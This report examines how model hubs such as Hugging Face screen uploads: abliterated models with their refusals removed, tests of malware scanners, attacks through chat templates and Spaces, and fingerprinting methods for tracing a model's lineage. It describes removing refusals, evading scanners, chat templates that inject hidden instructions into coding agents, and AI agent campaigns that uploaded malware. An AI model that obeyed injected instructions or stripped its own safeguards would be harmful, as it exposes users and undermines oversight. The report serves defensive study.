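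Weidmann also told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable for a model to say, and that this created a climate in which he did not want to work. He thought that if only powerful people had unrestricted models, the existing distribution of power would become permanent. He was also working to keep his tool available in case hubs such as Hugging Face started taking down abliterated models. He has since died, according to Newsbomb's Greek news report *«Η μάχη για την ελευθερία της σκέψης»*. In his last post, he warned that control over AI models could come to threaten freedom of thought as well as freedom of expression.

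The tool argument is strongest for models that only supply information the user could find elsewhere, and weaker for models that do part of the work. A search engine can point to an article about a software flaw, but in tests Anthropic published in September, an open model sometimes wrote working code to exploit one. Hunter's observation also counts against the comparison, since a search engine does not praise a user's plan to build a bomb.

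Some people who worry about these models also see lawful uses for them. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice tests AI systems for safety and helped the Financial Times examine altered models, told NPR that the models could help catch criminals and support cybersecurity research. Hunter said that police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack. Ordinary users also complain that mainstream chatbots refuse innocent requests.

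SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a business that sells access to models that don't refuse requests, so that defenders can reproduce what an attacker would do. Its co-founder says that this lets them "move as fast as possible". Some security firms find these models valuable for testing defences, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models for the job. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them for harm. The models may be both useful for defence and used for harm, and a hub that offers anonymous downloads cannot tell which a user intends.

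Open-model advocates add that a hub should consider only the danger a model adds to what is already available. *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), calls this the marginal risk, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. The institute found little evidence of such risk and argued that some measures would work better at later stages on the way to harm. NIST makes a similar point about weapons, for which controls on physical materials may matter much more than a model's output. The principle still holds, but the institute's finding dates from 2023, and the open models of 2026 are much more capable.

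The marginal risk of one upload also differs from the marginal risk of a hub's policy. One more abliterated model adds almost nothing when a downloader can already choose from 6,500 others. A hub that judged each upload separately on this basis would never remove any, even if the whole collection made harm considerably easier. To measure the effect of screening, a hub would have to compare hosting such models with hosting none, in which case people would have to make their own or look elsewhere.

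Srikumar and colleagues draw a comparison with encrypted messaging. Studies found that messaging services could often act effectively against abuse without reading messages, for example by using reports from recipients, although critics had said this was impossible. A hub could rely on complaints in the same way, and this works for some models. Transformer reported in June that Hugging Face was hosting tools for making fake nude images of named American politicians. The people in those images have good reason to complain and can identify the model they object to.

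Someone who downloads malware is its victim and may well report the file. Nobody has the same reason to report a model that helps with break-ins or poisons. The person who downloads it got what they wanted, and the victim of an attack has no way of knowing which model, if any, the attacker used. Complaints about hazardous models therefore come mainly from journalists and researchers who go looking for them, and the hub deals with whatever they find.

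In a 2024 paper, Andrew Arditi and his colleagues showed that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request, and that removing that part made the model much more willing to answer. Abliteration grew out of that discovery. Asked whether hubs should allow abliterated models, Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts that someone could in principle check. Perhaps the most important is how many people would give up if hubs stopped offering finished models. Woodward's concern about mass distribution depends on the assumption that many would. Weidmann's plans to keep his tool available suggest that he expected its users to go elsewhere. A hub could learn something by removing a group of models and tracking whether copies appeared on other sites and how many people downloaded them, but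 it could not tell how many of those people meant harm.

Another factual question is whether nearly all the danger comes from a few base models. If it does, a short list of those models might cover most of it, and testing millions of derivatives would be wasteful. But if fine-tuning can give a modest model dangerous new abilities, such a list would miss the worst cases. The answer may differ between subjects, because a specialist can add training data about some fields more easily than about others.

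Everyone cares about the scanner's accuracy, but people would accept different error rates. Someone who fears a single catastrophic attack might accept thousands of wrongly flagged projects to prevent it. A student whose legitimate model disappears from the hub suffers a certain harm for an uncertain and perhaps very small benefit to others. Measurements of the scanner cannot determine how many such removals are justified to prevent one attack.

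People also disagree about whether a hub is responsible for what strangers do with the files it hosts. A library is not responsible for its readers' crimes, but few people would excuse a shop that gave away lock-picking kits labelled for burglary. Hugging Face is like the library when it hosts a general model and like the shop when it hosts one marketed for ransomware. Most abliterated models fall somewhere in between.

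Weidmann's concern about power would remain even if the scanner never made a mistake, because somebody would still have to decide which harms count and who may still have models that could help cause them. Supporters of screening have to say who should make those decisions, and Weidmann's side has to explain what it would do if an open model could take a beginner to a working biological weapon, since a hub that scanned only for malware would give that model to anyone who asked.

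## Do current scanners catch the malicious files they were built for?

A scan for hazardous models would be added to a pipeline that Hugging Face built to find malware. Malware should be easier to detect, because a malicious file has to do something to the user's computer and a researcher can check whether it did. If the current scanners often miss malware, there is less reason to trust the same pipeline to find hazardous models.

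Scanners missed many malicious files in 2024. JFrog reported roughly 100 malicious models on the hub that year. Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value* described a scan of more than 400,000 models, which found 3,354 that used functions able to run arbitrary code. Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of those (40%) as unsafe. Protect AI attributed most of the gap to the limits of the hub's scanner, which then read only pickles. A model that can run code isn't necessarily malicious, and the same post advertised Protect AI's own scanner, Guardian. The hub had not yet added Guardian or JFrog's scanner, so the 40% describes a weaker system than today's. But in early 2025 ReversingLabs still found malicious pickle models on the hub, and according to The Next Web (2026), their creators had found a way past picklescan.

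More recently, Ali and Case (2026, *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*) built a runtime scanner called ModelShield, compared it with six other tools, and then ran it on 145,000 recent uploads.

### How ModelShield works

A program has to make a request to the operating system, known as a system call, to open a file, connect to the internet or start another program. ModelShield loads and runs a model in an isolated process and records these calls. An attacker can disguise malicious code in many ways, but the code can't do much harm without making system calls.

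Loading a harmless model can also produce thousands of calls, most of them from the machine-learning library and other supporting software. A scanner therefore has to identify which calls the model itself caused.

ModelShield replaces the library's functions for loading and running models with versions that do the same work but first attach a label to it. A monitor inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, reads the label each time the model makes a system call. Any program the model starts gets the same label. ModelShield can then separate the model's actions from the computer's other activity, and can distinguish calls made while the model was loading from those made while it was running. Some attacks begin only when the model runs, so ModelShield also generates a suitable input to run it on, such as a random image for an image model.

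Finally, ModelShield compares the labelled calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, including data theft, ransomware and secret cryptocurrency mining. Most patterns require several steps in order. Opening a sensitive file is usually not enough for a flag, because ordinary software sometimes does this too. One pattern for stolen credentials requires the model to read the file, connect to an outside address and send data. Where a pattern links reading to sending, ModelShield can also check that the amount sent is plausible given the amount read.

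### Seven tools on the same files

Ali and Case ran the comparison on the 336 files that Kellas and colleagues assembled, and counted a file as flagged if the tool reported it or refused to load it.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files flagged (of 84) | Harmless files flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Permits only functions that the model's library needs | 84 (100%) | 51 (20%) |
| ModelScan | Looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones | 75 (89%) | 16 (6%) |
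| picklescan | Looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones | 79 (94%) | 16 (6%) |
| Fickling | Analyses a pickle's instructions | 2 (2%) | 252 (100%) |
| ModelAudit | Looks for dangerous functions and known security flaws | 82 (98%) | 91 (36%) |
| DynaHug | Runs the model and looks for unusual system calls | 84 (100%) | 252 (100%) |
| ModelShield | Runs the model and looks for harmful behaviour | 47 (56%) | 0 (0%) |

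Picklescan does fairly well. Its 16 false alarms all came from `getattr`, a function that JFrog's scanner examines more closely. ModelScan, Protect AI's free tool, flagged the same 16 harmless files and missed a few more malicious ones than Picklescan did.

Two rows reflect a poor fit between the tool and the test. DynaHug learned normal system calls from models that generate text, so it treated every other kind of model as abnormal. It is designed to be trained separately on each type of model. Fickling, the scanner from Trail of Bits, could not read PyTorch's archive formats and crashed on some other files. It did much better on the malicious models that Ali and Case later found on the hub.

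ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the 84 malicious files, though most of the missed files did no harm. One was mislabelled and contained no attack. Four had faults, such as a missing file, that stopped the attack from working. Another 23 ran successfully but did nothing harmful, and 16 of those only printed text on the screen.

The last nine files could have acted on a different computer. Five needed software packages that the test machine lacked, and ModelShield caught all five once Ali and Case installed them. The other four were written for Windows, and ModelShield runs on Linux. Excluding the 28 faulty, mislabelled and harmless files, ModelShield caught 47 of 56 (84%) at first and 52 of 56 (93%) with the extra packages.

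Scanners follow different policies on harmless code. Protect AI's rule for Guardian would flag a model that only prints a greeting when it is opened, while ModelShield and JFrog's scanner clear code that does no harm.

The Windows files are a more serious gap, because both the fake Privacy Filter and Mir2k delivered Windows malware. ModelShield's listed formats do not include GGUF, which Mir2k used. A hub could run a second copy of the scanner on Windows and install more packages, but it could never reproduce every computer on which people open models.

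The test collection may also make false alarms look rarer than they are. When Kellas and colleagues tested an earlier runtime scanner by Casey and colleagues, it flagged none of the 252 harmless files. But when Casey's team had run the scanner on models from Hugging Face, 84% of the models it flagged were harmless, according to Ali and Case.

None of the seven tools is Guardian, JFrog's scanner or Cisco's extended ClamAV, so the comparison offers no independent measure of them.

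### Permitting only known functions

Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to permit known functions instead of blocking a list of dangerous ones. It reads the source code of the library that produced a model and works out which functions are needed to load an ordinary model from that library. It then replaces Python's usual pickle loader with one that refuses to run any other function. The analysis takes about 14 seconds for a typical library and needs repeating only when the library changes.

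If a file mentions a function that is not on the list, PickleBall substitutes an empty placeholder and keeps loading the file. It stops only if something tries to use the placeholder. Many harmless models contain leftovers from training that aren't needed to run them, such as the name of the method used to adjust the weights, and the placeholders allow these models to load.

PickleBall and PyTorch's restricted loader both stopped all 84 attacks, including those that used functions that were not on any blacklist. PyTorch's loader refused 95 of the 252 harmless files, while PickleBall refused 51. PickleBall refused fewer because it makes a separate list of allowed functions for each library, whereas PyTorch uses one short list for all of them.

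PickleBall loaded every model from 11 of the 16 libraries, and 44 of the 51 refusals involved two versions of YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models. Those files referred to some functions by a shorter name than the one in the library's code, so PickleBall did not recognise them. Better handling of names might prevent many of the refusals. Others would be harder to prevent. For example, two speech models opened a second pickle after they had loaded.

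A hub could not simply add PickleBall to its scanners. Someone has to specify which library a model came from before PickleBall can choose the right list, and Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before they could analyse it. Permitted functions might also do harm in combination, although nobody had seen such an attack when Kellas and colleagues wrote. PickleBall works best as protection on the user's own computer, where a refusal delays one person. These results suggest that on a hub page, one harmless pickle in five would carry a warning.

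### Malicious models among recent uploads

Ali and Case also ran ModelShield on models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They took 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope, a hub run by Alibaba, and 10,000 from Kaggle, a data-science site. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in every 2,600 scanned there.

Two of the 41 were real malware. Most of the others were demonstrations by people looking for gaps in scanners, and at least 24 had "bypass" in their names. The demonstrations still count as malicious in the study because they did something harmful when they ran, such as starting a command shell.

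ModelScan caught 29% of the 41 models, picklescan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. DynaHug could analyse only five of them. Picklescan had caught 94% of the malicious files in the test collection, but the drop is not surprising, because many of these models were made to get past scanners like it. The 56% is therefore a fair guide to how picklescan does against attackers who have studied it, though it probably understates how well it does against careless ones.

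These percentages also overstate ModelShield's performance. It scores 100% because the 41 malicious models are the ones it found, and any it missed are not counted. To see how many it might have missed, Ali and Case ran the other scanners on 10,000 of the models and checked by hand everything that any of them flagged. Nearly all the flags were false alarms, but eight models were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five. Two of the three it missed crashed before their attack began, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it. If ModelShield caught the same share throughout, the 105,000 uploads held about 66 malicious models, though eight is a small sample for an estimate.

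Hugging Face's warnings did worse than any of the four static scanners. When ModelShield found the 41 models, the hub had flagged six of them, some of the files in a seventh, and nothing in the other 34 (83%). Picklescan alone caught more, although it is part of the hub's pipeline. The hub may have been running an older version of picklescan, or it may require stronger evidence before showing a warning.

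Some scans may not have finished. One of the two real pieces of malware claimed to be a Qwen language model and opened a reverse shell, which connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker type commands on it. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that three days after the upload, every scanner on the hub had either found no issue or was still waiting to run. By then the model had 108 downloads. Its weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the only model file was 10 kilobytes. Checking the file size against the model card would have revealed the mismatch, but none of the malware scanners made that check.

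The hub did flag the other piece of malware, which collected information about the victim's computer and sent it to outside servers. According to Ali and Case, the malware was still available in September 2026, more than four months later.

Ali and Case kept ModelShield running on Hugging Face until 19 August. It scanned 224,164 models in that time and found 105 more malicious ones, at about the same rate as before. Two were real malware, which ModelShield caught one hour and three hours after upload. Such quick detection is possible because the median scan takes about 12 seconds. Over both periods, roughly one upload in 80,000 was real malware, and demonstrations outnumbered it by more than thirty to one.

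Ali and Case also gave GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, the records of 10,000 models that ModelShield had judged harmless. It found one malicious model, and they added a pattern to catch similar ones. It also labelled a harmless model malicious with high confidence, so a person had to review its findings.

Running uploads is riskier for a hub than only reading them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how, in July, a malicious dataset ran code on one of the machines that process datasets for the hub. From there the intruder, a system of autonomous AI agents, collected passwords and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with public models. The machines that process datasets had nothing to do with scanning, but a runtime scanner would open every suspicious upload on purpose, so it would need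 very strong isolation from the hub's other systems.

### Attacks outside the weights

The scanners in the comparison read or run model files. Several of the largest incidents of 2026 relied on something else in the repository.

The fake Privacy Filter's model card told users to run the malicious script. The repository reached the top of the hub's trending list before Hugging Face removed it. HiddenLayer believes the attackers inflated its download count, which reached about 244,000 in under 18 hours. Of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns. The number of victims is unknown and may be far smaller than the download count.

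HiddenLayer then found six more repositories with a nearly identical script, all uploaded by one other account on 24 April, almost two weeks earlier. The script was the same in all six, so once someone had reported one of them, an exact hash match would have found the other five. It would not have found the fake Privacy Filter, whose script was slightly different. Hugging Face removed the fake release after HiddenLayer reported it. Whether or not the hub's scanners had flagged the script, they had not kept the repository from reaching the top of the trending list.

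The five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found in November also had working, ordinary weights. Two belonged to the Mir2k campaign. The other three came from a second account and targeted AI coding agents, which can run commands on their owner's computer. When a user typed a certain phrase, the chat template inserted a false instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. Düzgün says that antivirus programs do not detect the program hidden in one of the Mir2k files. All five models were still online on 27 November, with 2,428 downloads in total. That number had reached 2,807 when Hugging Face removed them two days later, according to 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, a Hong Kong news report.

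Pillar Security (2025) showed that a chat template could carry hidden instructions, and in June 2025 it warned Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models at home, about this kind of attack. Pillar Security says the replies indicated that neither platform considered the problem its own weakness, and that both left it to users to vet models. Seventeen months after the warning, Düzgün found the method in real attacks.

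*Canary*, a tool that checks templates without loading the model, examined more than 130,000 templates from about 185,000 GGUF models and found 24 that were dangerous. Twenty would run code on the user's computer if the software that loaded them was vulnerable. The other four only changed what the model wrote, so a malware scanner that looks for code would pass them. One of these inserted a link into the conversation and told the model not to mention that it had been instructed to do so.

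Canary's developer reports no false positives, but nobody else seems to have checked this. The project describes its findings as prompts for human review rather than verdicts. Its 24 and Düzgün's five are hard to compare because the scans ran at different times and may have treated test files differently.

The AI-run campaign of November put its code in yet another place. The first fake model, on 24 November, hid the same password-stealing program in Python files and in two pickles. Anyone who allowed the repository to run its own code would have started the program. According to ThreatRoundup, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an agent from a system called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the models. JFrog could not identify who was directing the agent. In a test run, the agent published its own access key and database password.

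The model that Hugging Face gave no warning about appeared five hours later. It contained only code and settings, without weights. The current version of PyTorch would have blocked the first model's pickles by default, but it cannot block a Python file that the user has agreed to run. JFrog found no sign that the campaign had any victims other than the agent itself.

Other attackers don't use models. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, JFrog) describes how the people behind a malicious JavaScript package used the hub in April 2026 to distribute their malware and to store stolen data in private datasets. At the end of November, attackers created 3,501 Spaces that advertised cheats for computer games and led visitors to password-stealing software on another site. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of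 fake game-cheat pages* (2026) reports JFrog's view that the attackers expected each batch of pages to last only a couple of days and had the next one ready. A model scanner would find nothing to flag in these pages because they are just text with a link.

### Testing a file before publishing it

Ali and Case assume that an attacker knows the weaknesses of the hub's scanners and tries a file on them before uploading it. This is reasonable, because Picklescan, ModelScan, Fickling and ModelAudit are all free to download, and anyone can run them on their own computer as often as they like. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. The ARTEX agent created nine small test repositories in a few hours to see how one piece of software handled them.

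Researchers publish many of these methods so that scanner makers can improve their tools. Ali and Case tested 29 published ways of disguising an attack. Picklescan recognised 14, Fickling 18, ModelAudit 19 and ModelShield all 29. The test somewhat favoured ModelShield, because Ali and Case chose attacks that did something visible when they ran. The result still suggests that watching behaviour is harder to evade than checking names on a list, because an attacker can change how the code looks far more easily than what it has to do.

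Anyone who wanted to publish a hazardous model on a hub that screened for them could use the same approach. If the fingerprinting tool or test questions were public, they could keep altering the model and rerunning the check until it passed. Keeping the check secret would slow them down, but they could still upload trial versions from a new account and see the results if the hub displayed them on the page. The hub could limit how many new uploads it checks per account each day, or delay the results, though either measure would inconvenience honest users.

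ModelShield works because malware has to make system calls that ordinary models have no reason to make. The hub would also lose this advantage when screening for hazardous models, because a model makes the same calls whether it is explaining how to produce a poison or how to bake bread.

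## Can uploads be matched against fingerprints of known models?

If specialists kept a list of dangerous models, a hub would only have to recognise a listed model, or one made from it, even if someone uploaded it under a different name. Comparing file hashes takes almost no computation, while methods that still work after heavy changes to a model have to read its weights or run it. The easiest evidence to collect is what the uploader says about the model.

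### The base-model tag

Uploaders can name a model's parent in the `base_model` field at the top of the model card. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the hub then shows the parent on the model's page and lets visitors find other models listed with the same parent. The hub can work out whether the derivative is a fine-tune, a merge, a compressed copy or an adapter, but it takes the parent's name from the uploader. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe the resulting family tree as "almost entirely on the honor system".

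Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face named a parent. Some of the others have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch. The 30% figure may also be a little low. Horwitz and colleagues found that over half of models had no model card, while Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found that only a third of 1.86 million models lacked one.

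A hub could fill some of the gaps from other text in the repository. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a simple program that extracted model names from the rest of the card, with the tag removed, and found the right parent for 54.3% of 2,055 derived models. Settings files often record the starting model too. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports such a record, in the settings or the card, for 93% of the models in its dataset, but many of these records were only the name of a folder on the developer's own computer.

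All of this text comes from the uploader, so it works best when the uploader has no reason to hide a model's origin. Someone who wants downloads has a good reason to name a famous parent, but someone avoiding a list can leave the field blank or name a harmless model. Family names can also mislead. According to public documentation that Cisco (2026) examined, some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models descend from Qwen, while others use weights from NVIDIA or from Meta's Llama.

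For an adapter, the tag may be the only practical clue to the base model. An adapter is a small file of changes that the user applies to a base model when loading it. It contains none of the base model's own weights, so the methods below have little to compare until somebody combines the two. Horwitz and colleagues found that people adapting newer models such as Llama 3 overwhelmingly used adapters. An adapter works properly only with the model it was made for, so an uploader who put a false base model in the tag would have to tell users the real one somewhere else.

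### Exact hashes

The file hashes that Hugging Face already uses for the VirusTotal lookup could also identify exact copies of listed models. Converting a model to another format or compressing it changes the hash, so the list would need a separate entry for each known version.

Hugging Face would probably have to run this check itself. According to a forum reply from Triskel Data Deterministic AI in *Model File Lookup by SHA256 Hash*, the hub has no public way to look up a file by its hash, so a researcher with a list of hashes could not directly search for the repositories that held those files.

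### Matching files piece by piece

Hugging Face also computes hashes for small pieces of files. Its storage system, Xet, splits each file into chunks of about 64 kilobytes and stores identical chunks only once, even across repositories. According to Hugging Face's *Xet Chunk-Level Deduplication Specification*, a program reads through the file, computing a number from the last few bytes, and ends the chunk when that number fits a set pattern. Because the cuts depend on the content rather than the distance from the start of the file, inserting a few bytes changes the chunk around them but leaves later chunks the same.

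This makes chunks much harder to disguise than whole files. Suppose a listed model has seven billion weights, each stored in two bytes. It takes up 14 gigabytes, or about 214,000 chunks. The table shows roughly how many of those chunks different uploads would contain.

| Upload | Chunks shared with the listed model |
|---|---|
| Copy under a new name, with a new model card | All 214,000 |
| Copy with altered text at the start of each weight file | All but a few |
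| Version with 30% of its weights edited and the rest untouched | About 150,000 (70%) |
| Version fine-tuned throughout | None, or almost none |
| Copy compressed to four bits per weight | None, or almost none |

The third row is close to what abliteration can do. The method described by Arditi and his colleagues edits the matrices that each layer uses to pass on its results, which hold roughly 30% of the weights in a Llama-style model. If the uploader saves the edited model in the original number format, about 70% of it should be identical to the original, byte for byte. The positions of the changed chunks would also show which matrices were edited.

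Fine-tuning defeats the method because it makes small changes throughout the model. A chunk in this example holds about 33,000 weights, so even if training changed only one weight in a thousand, a typical chunk would contain about 33 changed weights, and a single change gives the chunk a new hash. Compression also changes every chunk, but the list's maintainer could compress the listed model with popular tools and add the resulting chunks to the list.

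A hub could compare only a sample of chunks. When Xet looks for duplicates across the whole hub, it checks only the first chunk of each file and the roughly one in 1,024 chunks whose hash meets a numerical condition. The condition depends only on the chunk's content, so the same chunks qualify in every copy. About 209 of the 214,000 chunks would qualify, and the edited version would share about 146 of them.

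An upload should share hardly any fingerprints with an unrelated model. But two otherwise different models might contain the same image-recognition component, so the hub would have to consider how much matches and which parts.

Nobody appears to have proposed or tried using chunk hashes to screen uploads, and Hugging Face describes them only as a way to save storage and transfer time. They may be the most neglected option, because the hub has already done most of the computing. The main weakness is that many altered models on the hub are also compressed, and screening would miss them unless the list included compressed versions.

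### Comparing weights

To recognise a fine-tuned model, a hub has to measure similarity instead of looking for identical data. One way is to write out all the weights of each model as a single long list of numbers, *u* and *v*, and compute their cosine similarity:

cosine = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (|*u*| × |*v*|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common. In *HuRef*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that this direction hardly moves once a language model has finished most of its original training, even if somebody fine-tunes the model. Deliberately training a model to move away from its original direction damaged the model.

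This comparison is easy to fool. A model's neurons, the units that make up each layer, have no natural order, so someone can shuffle them without changing the model's answers as long as they rearrange the connecting weights to match. The list of weights then looks unrelated to the original. To address this, Zeng and colleagues used the weights to compute three quantities that this kind of rearrangement doesn't change.

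### Comparing activations

Another solution is to compare the models' activations, the numbers their neurons produce when they read a text. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares two models by feeding both the same 200 texts and recording the activations in one layer.

Let *X* be the table of activations from the suspect model, with one row for each of the *m* texts and one column for each neuron. Let *Y* be the same table for the listed model. The two models may have different numbers of neurons. REEF first multiplies each table by its own transpose, which is the same table with its rows and columns swapped:

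*K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ

Both results are square tables with *m* rows and *m* columns. The number in row 1 and column 2 of *K* measures how alike the suspect model's responses to texts 1 and 2 are. REEF then subtracts the average response using the matrix *H* = *I* − (1/*m*)*J*, where *I* is the identity matrix and *J* is a matrix of ones. The amount that the two tables have in common is:

HSIC(*X*, *Y*) = trace(*KHLH*) ÷ (*m* − 1)²

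The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. REEF's final score, called centred kernel alignment or CKA, scales this to lie between 0 and 1:

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = HSIC(*X*, *Y*) ÷ √(HSIC(*X*, *X*) × HSIC(*Y*, *Y*))

A tiny example shows why shuffling doesn't help an evader. Take three texts and a listed model with two neurons, whose activations are (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, −2). Somebody swaps the two neurons, so the copy's activations are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−2, 0). The cosine similarity between these two sets of six numbers is exactly 0. But both models give the same table of text-to-text comparisons:

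| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Text 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Text 3 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

CKA is therefore 1. A different model with activations (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0) would score 4 ÷ √(40 × 4), or about 0.32.

The same holds for a model of any size. Shuffling neurons multiplies *X* by a permutation matrix *P*, and since *PP*ᵀ = *I*, the product (*XP*)(*XP*)ᵀ is still *XX*ᵀ. Multiplying every activation by a constant doesn't change the fraction either, because the constant cancels out.

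Zhang and colleagues tested REEF on versions of Meta's seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model and compared REEF with the cosine similarity of the weights.

| What developers did to Llama 2 | Cosine of weights | REEF score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned it on 370 million tokens (Vicuna) | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned it on 1.8 billion tokens (WizardMath) | 0.025 | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned it in stages, on 700 billion tokens in total (Llemma) | 0.010 | 0.996 |
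| Cut it down to 1.3 billion weights (Sheared Llama) | 0.000 | 0.968 |
| Shuffled its neurons | 0.000 | 1.000 |

Unrelated models scored about 0.22 on REEF in the same layer. Zhang and colleagues report three scores for a merged model called FuseChat that match three of their scores for cut-down models to four decimal places. This looks like a copying error, so these results need caution.

The low cosines for fine-tuned models also conflict with what Zeng and colleagues found. Bin Adil and Aamir agree with them, and say that the cosine is the decisive test that needs the fewest resources for most models whose makers are not trying to hide anything.

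REEF has done less well in other researchers' tests. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports a test with 22 suspect models, where the possible parents included close relatives of the right one. REEF ranked the right parent first for 15 of the 22 and in the top three for 21. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) measures how often each of seven methods gives a true descendant a higher score than a model that isn't one. On models built from GPT-2, a small older language model, CKA did this for 86% of pairs, while three methods that compared weights directly did it for every pair. Comparing activations may work better on disguised models, but comparing weights seems more accurate when nobody has disguised the model.

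### Tracing lineage on real models

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, compares weights without downloading the whole model. The index at the start of a safetensors file gives the position of every tensor, so the tool can request only the bytes it needs. For each large matrix it reads 32 blocks of 16,384 weights. The blocks' positions depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so two models with the same structure are sampled in the same places. For a model of seven billion weights, the tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes, which takes around two minutes on an ordinary connection.

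The tool compares the samples with stored fingerprints of 37 base models. It calculates a probability from four kinds of evidence, including the cosine of the sampled weights and how much the weights vary from layer to layer. It reports a match only at 0.90 or above, and labels the evidence suggestive between 0.50 and 0.90. Bin Adil and Aamir set a high threshold because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match.

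In July 2025 an anonymous group published evidence that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. A statistic computed from each model's weights had a correlation of 0.927 between the two, whereas unrelated models usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the claim, and the group's analysis disappeared from the web. A hub that labelled an upload as a derivative of a dangerous model would face similar disputes, so it would need a method that the uploader could rerun.

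Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on 15 models whose publishers had documented their parent models. They scored 13 and kept the other two as examples of known limits. The tool identified the right parent for all 13 and reported no false matches in 107 comparisons with the wrong parent. It also matched a four-bit copy of a Mistral model to the original after reading 149 megabytes of the copy's 4.4-gigabyte GGUF file. The copy had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

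Other tools of 2026 have done about as well:

- Zeng et al. (2026), in *AWM*, report no errors on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. Each comparison took under 30 seconds on one graphics card.
- *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports perfect scores on 29 pairs, both for its own method and for an adapted version of HuRef.
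- Cisco's Model Provenance Kit first compares how two models are built, then their weights. Particle.news' *Cisco Launches Open-Source Toolkit to Verify AI Model Lineage* gives its accuracy as 96.4% on 111 pairs. All four errors were missed matches after extreme changes to a model, so the kit made no false ones.

These tests are small compared with a hub of over three million repositories. If modelDNA's true false-match rate were 2.8%, it would still make no false matches in 107 comparisons about one time in twenty. Most of the developers tested their own methods, and the paper on spectral fingerprints lists accidental matches in large collections as a subject for further study. Still, the tests suggest that recognising an ordinary fine-tune of a known model is no longer very difficult.

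Merges were harder until recently, because a merge has several parents. Most merging tools take a weighted average of the parents' weights, and modelDNA samples every model in the same places. The samples from a merge, *y*, should therefore be the same weighted average of the samples from its parents:

*y* ≈ *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + …, where the shares *a*₁, *a*₂, … add up to 1

The parents usually descend from one base model and are almost identical, so solving this equation directly gives very unstable answers. Bin Adil and Aamir first subtract the base model's samples from everything and work with the differences. The creator of Monarch-7B published its recipe as 36%, 34% and 30% of three parents, and the tool recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. A hub could use this to estimate how much of a listed model went into a merge, but it would need to guess the possible parents first.

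The tool has known gaps. It compares models layer by layer, so it found no match for SOLAR, which its developers made by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers. It also cannot read repositories that contain only pickle files. Shuffling a model's neurons defeats three of the tool's four kinds of evidence. The fourth still works, and Bin Adil and Aamir treat a match on it alone as a sign that somebody has disguised the model.

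Zhang and colleagues argue that evading REEF by retraining is impractical, because the models they retrained to evade it became unusable. Bin Adil and Aamir do not claim to catch a determined evader, and they point to published attacks that defeated fingerprints researchers had believed to be robust.

### Comparing answers

The methods that need the most compute examine only a model's outputs, which requires running the model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether two models' outputs are more similar than one would expect from unrelated models. Even unrelated models will agree that Paris is the capital of France, so agreement means little without that baseline.

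Across more than 600 models with up to four billion weights, 90–95% of the reported matches were correct, and they included 80–90% of the true derivatives. These results are clearly worse than the best weight-based results.

*Stemma* (2026) describes a test that builds its questions from the listed model's word probabilities and then needs only text answers from the suspect model. The test assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to recognise the questions or alter its answers. That assumption is reasonable for a company checking whether a rival's chatbot uses its model, but it would be risky for a hub whose questions had leaked.

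Other researchers try to rebuild whole family trees of models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses the fact that a fine-tuned model gets better at predicting the examples it was trained on, and that its descendants inherit some of this advantage. If a group of models all predict one set of examples unusually well, they probably share an ancestor that was trained on it. The paper tests this on 25 trees without using any weights, but it needs the probability that each model assigns to a text.

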